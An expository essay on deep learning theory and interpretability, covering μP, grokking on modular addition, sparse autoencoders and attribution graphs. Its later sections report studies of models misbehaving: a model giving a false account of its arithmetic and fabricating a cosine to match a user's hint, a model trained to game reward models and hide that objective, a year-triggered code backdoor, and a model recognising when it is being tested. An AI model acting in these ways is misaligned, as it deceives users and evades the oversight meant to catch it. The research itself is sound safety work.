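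Later work cast doubt on the reasoning behind μP. The calculation assumes that a network's weights are random relative to its inputs, but that the changes to those weights line up with the inputs. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that in language models this assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, the learning rate carried over between widths because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. μP mainly gave wide networks a gentler start, and engineers could get most of that benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually. μP may therefore be good advice that rests on a partly mistaken argument, much as Carnot found the right limit for engines with a wrong idea of heat.

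### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see μP as an early piece of a larger theory, which they call "learning mechanics". Like mechanics in physics, it would start from first principles and make testable numerical predictions, in this case about averages over many weights and examples. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

Theorists can already solve some simplified networks exactly. A "deep linear" network, whose neurons only multiply and add, learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyse too, and they are either "lazy" or "rich" depending on how their starting weights shrink with width. A lazy network's weights barely move, so it keeps using the random features it began with, while a rich network develops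 new ones. Most real tasks need new features, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a theorem about lazy networks may explain why training succeeds without explaining how networks learn features.

The third kind of evidence consists of empirical regularities. Scaling laws are one example, and another involves the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. The one-weight network y = wx described earlier has a curvature of 8, and its training fails once the step size reaches 2/8, or 0.25. In a large network, the curvature can change during training. When each step uses the whole dataset, the curvature typically rises to about 2 divided by the step size and then stays near that level, where a simple calculation predicts that training will fail. Theorists have since found that the weights begin to oscillate, and that the oscillation pushes them towards regions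 where the loss curves less.

The fourth is that theorists can separate the effects of training settings such as the learning rate, as μP does. The last is that different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to grow more similar as the models improve, though this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity.

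Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology and the study of models' capabilities, personalities and goals as its psychology. They expect it to help with safety by giving regulators clear terms to describe AI systems and by helping interpretability researchers learn when their assumptions hold. One common assumption is that each concept in a network corresponds to a direction in the space of its internal values. Nobody has derived this from how networks learn, so nobody knows exactly where it fails. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, also calls mathematics critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations.

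### Doubts about the programme

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and a sceptic may conclude that none exists. Simon and colleagues answer that capable networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They admit that a theory of whole language models is far off, but think theories of small parts can be useful before then.

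They also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think human experts will stay involved for some time, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The first point looks weaker now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. The second still holds, because overseers who could not follow the theory would have to trust the systems they were supposed to check.

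*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on an online forum, agrees with Simon and colleagues that theories of learning and of data probably complement each other, but doubts how useful learning mechanics will be. The reviewer objects that most of its results explain facts that were already known. This is a weak test, because theorists can adjust an explanation until it fits. Newton's theory also explained Kepler's laws after they were known, but Edmond Halley then used it to predict the return of a comet. A comparable success for learning mechanics would be calculating a scaling law's exponents for a new dataset before anyone has trained a network on it.

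Engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with language models. μP is an exception, but the reviewer thinks people could have found it by experiment or from a simple example. The example above supports this, although a short derivation doesn't make a result less useful. Companies keep many of their methods private, so it is hard to know how often they use μP. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used versions of it. They add that configuration files suggest xAI used it for Grok-2, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a paper about it.

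The most important objection for safety is that learning mechanics does not try to discover which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could audit a model with it alone. Simon and colleagues accept this and leave questions of meaning largely to interpretability.

### Is the missing theory about data?

Some researchers think theorists have been studying the wrong thing, and that the data is the main reason deep learning works. The random-label experiment strongly supports them, because Inception's accuracy on new pictures fell from 86% to 10% when only the labels were changed. Any explanation of its success must therefore include how real labels relate to real pictures. There is also a mathematical proof that no learning method beats guessing on average across every possible way of labelling the world, so a method that works must suit some structure in its data.

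The same experiment shows that data cannot be the whole explanation. Inception and the plain network learned from the same pictures with the same labels, but Inception scored 33 points higher. Simon and colleagues conclude that the field needs a theory of both the data and the network, and the evidence supports this conclusion.

Theorists know a few things about natural data, such as that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that datasets may also contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect and organise them. But nobody has a mathematical description of human writing that is good enough to predict what a network will learn from it. Such a description might be more useful to safety researchers than a better theory of gradient descent, because developers choose their training data and would like to know how it will affect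 their models.

### Could anyone explain a language model completely?

Cheng argues that no theory will ever explain a language model fully, because its valuable abilities are exactly the ones that nobody can explain. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model, so that a set of human-readable rules described its behaviour on every input.
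2. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers wrote in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So there are no such rules, and whatever language models can do beyond expert systems cannot be put into rules.

The mistake is in the third step. The expert systems people wrote by hand were weak, but that doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be. Rules that fully described a language model would form an expert system exactly as capable as the model. Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a reason a model could not explain itself. But that theorem limits what a formal system can prove. Describing how a program works is a different matter, and even a short program can print its own complete code.

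A weaker version of the thesis is more plausible. Cheng mentions a 2025 result that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go also suggests that no short set of rules will reproduce everything a language model does. But people rarely need a complete explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a coding assistant leaks passwords can ignore how it chooses variable names. Researchers have also fully decoded a few small networks, so a learned ability can have a compact explanation.

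Cheng's advice on safety does not depend on the proof. A capable system could learn to appear aligned, and nobody can yet reliably tell from its internals whether it is. Cheng therefore wants developers to rely on limiting what a system can reach, just as no country protects its nuclear warheads merely by educating the guards. This is good advice while full explanations are missing, whether or not they are possible. It is hard to follow completely, though, because many people want AI systems to run programs and act on the internet for them, and each permission they grant makes them depend more on the system's alignment.

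### What a safety engineer would gain

If learning mechanics succeeds, a safety engineer could calculate before an expensive training run whether it would be stable and how low the loss would fall. If the theory also covered the order in which a model learns different kinds of pattern, the engineer would know when to pause training and inspect the model. The theory might also show which findings about small models carry over to large ones. Safety researchers often experiment on small models because they cost less to train, but they now have to test each finding again at a larger scale or hope that it holds.

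The engineer would still not know whether the finished model would deceive its users, because learning mechanics is meant to predict averages, which can hide rare misconduct just as the loss does. The engineer could not learn this from classical bounds either, even if they were tight, because the bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. But users bring situations that nobody sampled, and attackers look for inputs on which a model fails.

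Learning mechanics would also not satisfy people who believe in theory-first alignment, since they want a theory of how AI systems form goals. An engineer who wanted to know what a particular model had learned would still have to look inside it.

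## Modular addition, a small network fully decoded

The networks that researchers have analyzed most thoroughly do modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 is 3. The task is small, but nobody programmed a method into these networks, and researchers discovered the method they use only by examining the weights.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on this kind of arithmetic first memorised their training examples and failed on all others. The networks then suddenly began to get the others right too, long after there seemed to be nothing left to learn. Power and colleagues called this "grokking", after a word in a Robert Heinlein novel meaning to understand completely. Google PAIR, a research group, calls modular addition the fruit fly of grokking because so many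 researchers use it to study the effect.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights that added numbers modulo 113, so the count went from 112 back to 0. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

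The network had never seen those pairs, so it must have learned a general method. Its makers had not taught it that method or expected it to learn it. This is much like what the foolish onlooker proposed in Yudkowsky's parable of artificial addition.

### Adding on a clock

The method is easiest to follow with 12 numbers instead of 113. To add 8 and 7:

1. Turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210.
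2. Add the angles. The sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.
3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, and choose the highest score. The cosine is 1 for a whole number of turns and smaller for any other angle. If c is 3, then 8 + 7 − 3 is 12 hours, a full turn, so 3 scores 1.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on a circle. It can then add angles by multiplying and adding these numbers:

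cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 240 and 210 degrees, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees.

With a single circle, the right answer wins only narrowly. The neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error inside the network could make one of them win. A second circle with a different frequency, such as 5, helps because each hour is then 5 × 30 = 150 degrees, which puts neighbouring hours far apart. The network adds the scores from both circles.

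| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 2 and its neighbours score 0. The next-highest answers are 1 and 5, which each score 1, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1.

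Fourier analysis breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With 113 numbers, any single frequency would give some wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. If the scores from all five are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6.

### Evidence that the network works this way

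A search for waves in a network's weights may find them even if the network doesn't use them, so Nanda and colleagues tested what happened when they removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. They also deleted from the neurons' output only the ten signals that the method needs, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

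Jonas and Kording's experiment on the 6502 chip showed that damaging parts of a machine can suggest a false account of how it works. Nanda and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they had a formula that predicted the result of each deletion. The formula also accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

They then used two measures to look back at training. The "restricted loss" is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept, and the "excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, so the network was increasingly relying on the general method even though its results on unseen pairs had not improved. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers,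 because they needed larger weights than the general method did. Accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped only then.

A sudden new ability therefore had a gradual cause inside the network. This is encouraging for hopes of detecting dangerous abilities early in larger models, but the measures depend on the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the network after it had finished training. The researchers also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

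### Clocks and pizzas

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that some similar networks, trained to add modulo 59, also placed the numbers on circles but averaged the two points instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 is in the direction of 7:30, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 is in the direction of 1:30, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 3 on this clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues named this the "pizza" method, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and named Nanda's method the "clock".

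The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums (8, 10 and 12) but the same midpoint, the centre of the circle. The networks compensated by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. One pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

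The method a network used depended on attention, the step in which a transformer calculates how much information to take from each position in its input. This calculation gives the network a way to multiply, which the clock method needs. When Zhong and colleagues fixed attention to take equal amounts from every position, networks tended to use the pizza method. Only 34% of their successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained.

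If small changes in design could lead to different algorithms, an explanation of one network might not help with the next. Later work has greatly reduced this worry for modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the clock formula fitted a pizza network's outputs better than the pizza formula did. The network's neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency, and this weaker response corrected the errors on opposite pairs.

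Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then examined Zhong's trained networks and hundreds of new ones in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They found that in the supposed clock networks, too, the neurons received the sum of the two points, as in a pizza network. They concluded that a pure clock network is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Nanda's circles, key frequencies and scoring formula have held up well, but the account of how the network combines the two numbers probably needs correcting.

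McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a single description for all these networks, including deeper ones. They compared the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which combines several partial clues into one answer. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency in a network gives a similar but less precise clue, by favouring a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. The description covers many networks partly because it is so abstract, and predicting which sums a particular network is likely to get wrong would still require the details of that network.

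### Why training finds circles

An account of how the finished network works does not explain why gradient descent produced it. Nor does neural collapse, a well-known pattern in other classifiers, in which the network places all its classes equally far apart. For 113 answers, that would take 112 dimensions, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that networks trained on modular addition arrange their answers around a two-dimensional circle.

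*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific theory for two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that starts largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights usually wins, because it grows exponentially faster than the rest. Neurons that share a frequency end up spread evenly around its circle, so their individual errors cancel, as in a majority vote. He, Wang and colleagues proved much of this for neurons that square their input, which are easier to analyse than the usual kind.

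Theorists still disagree about how complete such explanations are. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier theories described the weights in terms of waves from the start, and so assumed part of what they needed to explain. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data. Researchers therefore had a mechanistic explanation for this task before they had a first-principles theory, which is still being developed.

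### Turning an explanation into a proof

A researcher can check an explanation by using it to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copy the number that gets the most.

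The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but the amount of computation grows too quickly for the method to work on larger networks. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the network to write shorter proofs. One used how the network's parts fit together to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is right on the others too. Even shorter proofs also used the attention pattern to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

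| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use how the parts fit together | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs need far less computation but guarantee less, because the explanation leaves out some of the network's behaviour. Better understanding can recover part of the lost guarantee. One refinement, based on the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary, raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. The guarantees also tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

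The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Each table of weights in the attention step is close to a simple pattern, with small deviations that look like noise. In practice these deviations cause little error when the network multiplies the tables together, but nobody knows why, so a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the resulting guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers.

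Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. Earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. These areas add up to roughly the total area under the curve, which is proportional to the cosine the network has to compute. The approximation was off by only 3% to 5%, but the best limit on the error they could prove without testing every input was 48% to 70%.

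Even loose proofs can help researchers choose between explanations. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended Nanda's account to networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained in the same way and found a different algorithm. Wilson Wu and colleagues turned both explanations into proofs, but neither proof gave a useful guarantee. A proof based on their own, more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks.

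### The cost of an explanation

Nanda's training run now takes about 21 minutes on one graphics chip, according to *Grokking on modular addition*, an online reproduction. Nanda and colleagues needed "significant amounts of manual effort" to work out what the network had learned, and other researchers were still correcting their account years later. GPT-3 has about 770,000 times as many weights, and nobody can write down in a few lines what it is supposed to compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

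The mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, adds that Nanda and colleagues could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier analysis, which mathematicians had developed two centuries earlier. A larger network might use a method that nobody has a name for, and researchers could then see it without recognising it. AI systems that are good at mathematics may help with this, and with the manual effort, but people would still need a way to check the systems' explanations.

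Modular addition is also an unusually easy case for safety. A formula gives the right answer, so researchers could tell when their explanation accounted for the behaviour they cared about. There is no similar formula for honesty, and a researcher who had decoded most of a language model could not assume that the rest was harmless.

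## Looking inside working language models

A language model in daily use does too many things for researchers to start from a formula for the right answer, as they could with modular addition. They have to find out which concepts the model represents and then how it combines them to produce a reply. Anthropic's researchers tried to do both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

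### More concepts than neurons

Single neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts. This worked fairly well for image networks, where researchers found a neuron that detected cars partly from the output of other neurons that detected wheels. But Amodei writes that in language models, the vast majority of neurons respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can use these patterns:

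| Concept | Value of neuron 1 | Value of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can check for a concept by multiplying the neurons' values by that concept's pattern and adding up the results. When a text is about tax, the check for tax gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The checks for cats and rain both give about −0.5, which the network can ignore. But a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 could not tell whether the text was about tax or rain.

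Superposition saves space, but concepts can interfere with one another. In a text about both cats and tax, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the check for each concept gives only 0.5. If all three concepts occur together, their patterns cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in ordinary text.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these mixtures. Researchers build one as follows:

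1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the values in one of its layers.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn each record into a much longer list of numbers, and then to rebuild the record from the list. Each position on the list is called a feature. It has its own pattern of neuron values, and the number in that position is the feature's strength.
3. The loss is the squared error of the rebuilt record plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero.
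4. The researchers, or another AI model, read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a label.

The penalty favours features that match concepts over features that match single neurons. To rebuild the values −0.5 and 0.87 one neuron at a time, the autoencoder would need two strengths that add up to 1.37. With a feature that has the tax pattern, it needs only one strength of 1.

The autoencoder finds concepts without researchers having to specify them in advance. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, Anthropic found more than 30 million features, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for kinds of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so most probably haven't been found yet. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to see whether it affects the model's behaviour. When Anthropic turned up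 a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. To trace the steps, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew attribution graphs, which link the features that contributed to one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

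1. Researchers train a "replacement model". It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding a layer's values it predicts what the model's neurons will compute from them, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run both models on one prompt. Wherever the replacement gets a value wrong, they add a correction, which nobody can interpret. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and do not try to explain them.
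3. With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. A program can then calculate how much each earlier feature added to it, by multiplying that feature's strength by the weight between the two.
4. The researchers delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings.
5. They test the resulting account by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

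### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and they lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

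When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to calculate and to explain calculations separately. Its explanations imitate training text in which people described their own methods. A model can therefore give a false account of its reasoning without intending to deceive, so asking it how it works is unreliable.

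The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no sums, where testing the model only on arithmetic would not have revealed it. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing that feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

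In another case, the graph showed the model doing something closer to dishonesty. The researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine. It divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach that one.

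These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the cosine problem, the researchers could not explain why the model used the person's answer, because that depends on attention, which the graphs do not explain.

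### A model with a hidden objective

Lindsey and colleagues mostly had a good idea of what they were looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether people could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. For example, when asked for a list of law schools, it might add a reminder to call the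 emergency services after witnessing a crime.

Four teams then investigated the model. According to Amodei, several of them worked out what was wrong, and some made productive use of interpretability tools. Marks later wrote in an online discussion that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to those tools, and that this should lead people to see interpretability as less necessary than they had thought. The search worked partly because the researchers had put documents about the objective into the data. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, there might be no such documents.

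Methods that used only the model's text gave weaker evidence. The model had learned not to reveal information about the flaws when answering as an assistant, so the researchers had it write in other roles. It revealed some of this information in 1.2% of attempts when writing the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when continuing a third-person description of the assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model and found a feature for the invented flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same texts when the conversation format was removed. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model would end a poem with a verse about the poem itself from about 48% to 12%. Nobody had directly trained this habit into the model. The drop is strong evidence that the features influenced the model's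 behaviour, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have found them, because Lindsey and colleagues already knew what they were looking for.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a harder version from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They trained it further to resist questioning, and it then almost never confessed, even in other roles. They then examined the 20 most active features in its replies. One was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would not have helped. The researchers are unsure whether finding the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

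### Simple probes and unstable features

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. To build a probe, researchers collect labelled examples and record the model's internal values for each. They fit one weight for each value, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other.

The task was to recognise prompts from users who wanted help with something harmful. The researchers disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others that used different jailbreaks and disguises.

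| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own values | Nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on new ones |

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector that used a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the data. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original values, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information.

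The autoencoder did help the researchers correct one flaw in their data. Its features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

Marks objected that the experiment did not show autoencoders find the wrong concepts. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better detector, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what the test measures. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and had earlier worked out how a network does modular addition, replied that the probe result was only one of several disappointments. He argued that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. The team made research on them a lower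 priority. Both men have a point, since the experiment is weak evidence about whether the features are real but shows that someone with good labelled examples may not need them.

Features are also unstable. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting values, and found that two of them shared only about 30% of their features. The penalty in the loss can distort features too. If there is a feature for the word "short", the autoencoder can lower the penalty slightly by leaving the feature for words beginning with S off whenever "short" appears. An auditor who relied on the S feature would miss that word. Two different sets of features can both be useful, but neither is then a complete list of what the model represents.

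### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

These results helped divide the field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses safety-related tasks that researchers can measure on current models and uses whatever method works best, even if it does not look inside the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls probes a "really boring technique" that works.

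His main example comes from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. Researchers found a direction in its internal activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model was running, so that they could see how the model behaved when it was less likely to notice the test. Barez and colleagues point out that the researchers did this without fully explaining how the model recognises tests. Interpretability gave Anthropic useful evidence about a model it was preparing to release by improving a behavioural test.

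Supporters of ambitious interpretability, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, still want a complete account of how models compute. They argue that a partial account can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexplained part. Gao suggests measuring progress by testing whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, starting with lenient tests and making them stricter. As part of this approach, OpenAI built small models with mostly zero weights so that they would be easier to decode.

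The computation required is a serious obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that training the kind of replacement model used for attribution graphs can take thousands of GPU-hours for a language model with only 9 billion weights. They expect ambitious work to take longer than pragmatic work to affect safety, but to be harder for a deceptive model to defeat. Pragmatic work is the better choice for models that companies will release next year, but it can't replace ambitious work for anyone who wants assurance about problems nobody has thought to test for.

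### Amodei's goal for 2027

In 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, correct any problems with further training, and scan it again. The 2027 goal was more optimistic than his own forecast that this would take five to ten years.

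In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that no current line of research would produce a highly reliable way to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He doubts interpretability in particular because its methods make errors, their results can't be compared with a known right answer, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system could also evade tests of its behaviour. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, so that one method may catch what another misses.

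Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were more critical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, which scientists rarely understand by tracing every small part. They would rather start from patterns across the whole network and work down. The success of linear probes supports this advice. But a probe can only detect something a person has already thought to look for, whereas tracing features sometimes turns up surprises. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the line that would end with one of them, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line ending in "habit".

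With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic's goal looks out of reach for now. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, and that making them clearly useful to automated auditors is still an open challenge. One study they cite found that mechanistic tools gave these auditors no clear advantage over behavioural tests. Nanda's forecast has held up better so far, although it concerns systems more capable than those researchers have been able to study.

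### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Barez and colleagues think behavioural tests are enough for many purposes and take fewer resources. Evidence about mechanisms adds most when a model may be hiding its intentions, or when developers need to know how it will behave outside the tested situations. Their clearest example is a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Yet a linear probe could be used to predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave.

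Barez and colleagues also say that showing a model lacks an ability requires mechanistic evidence, since tests can only show that it has one. But present methods are not good enough to provide it. Researchers who look for deception among the thousand most suspicious features may miss it in a feature with an innocent label. They may delete a circuit and not notice that the model has a backup. Or they may find nothing because the replacement model reaches the same answers as the original in a different way. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing story about a model leads auditors to trust it too much. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state how much of a model they examined, and claim only that they found no deception in that part.

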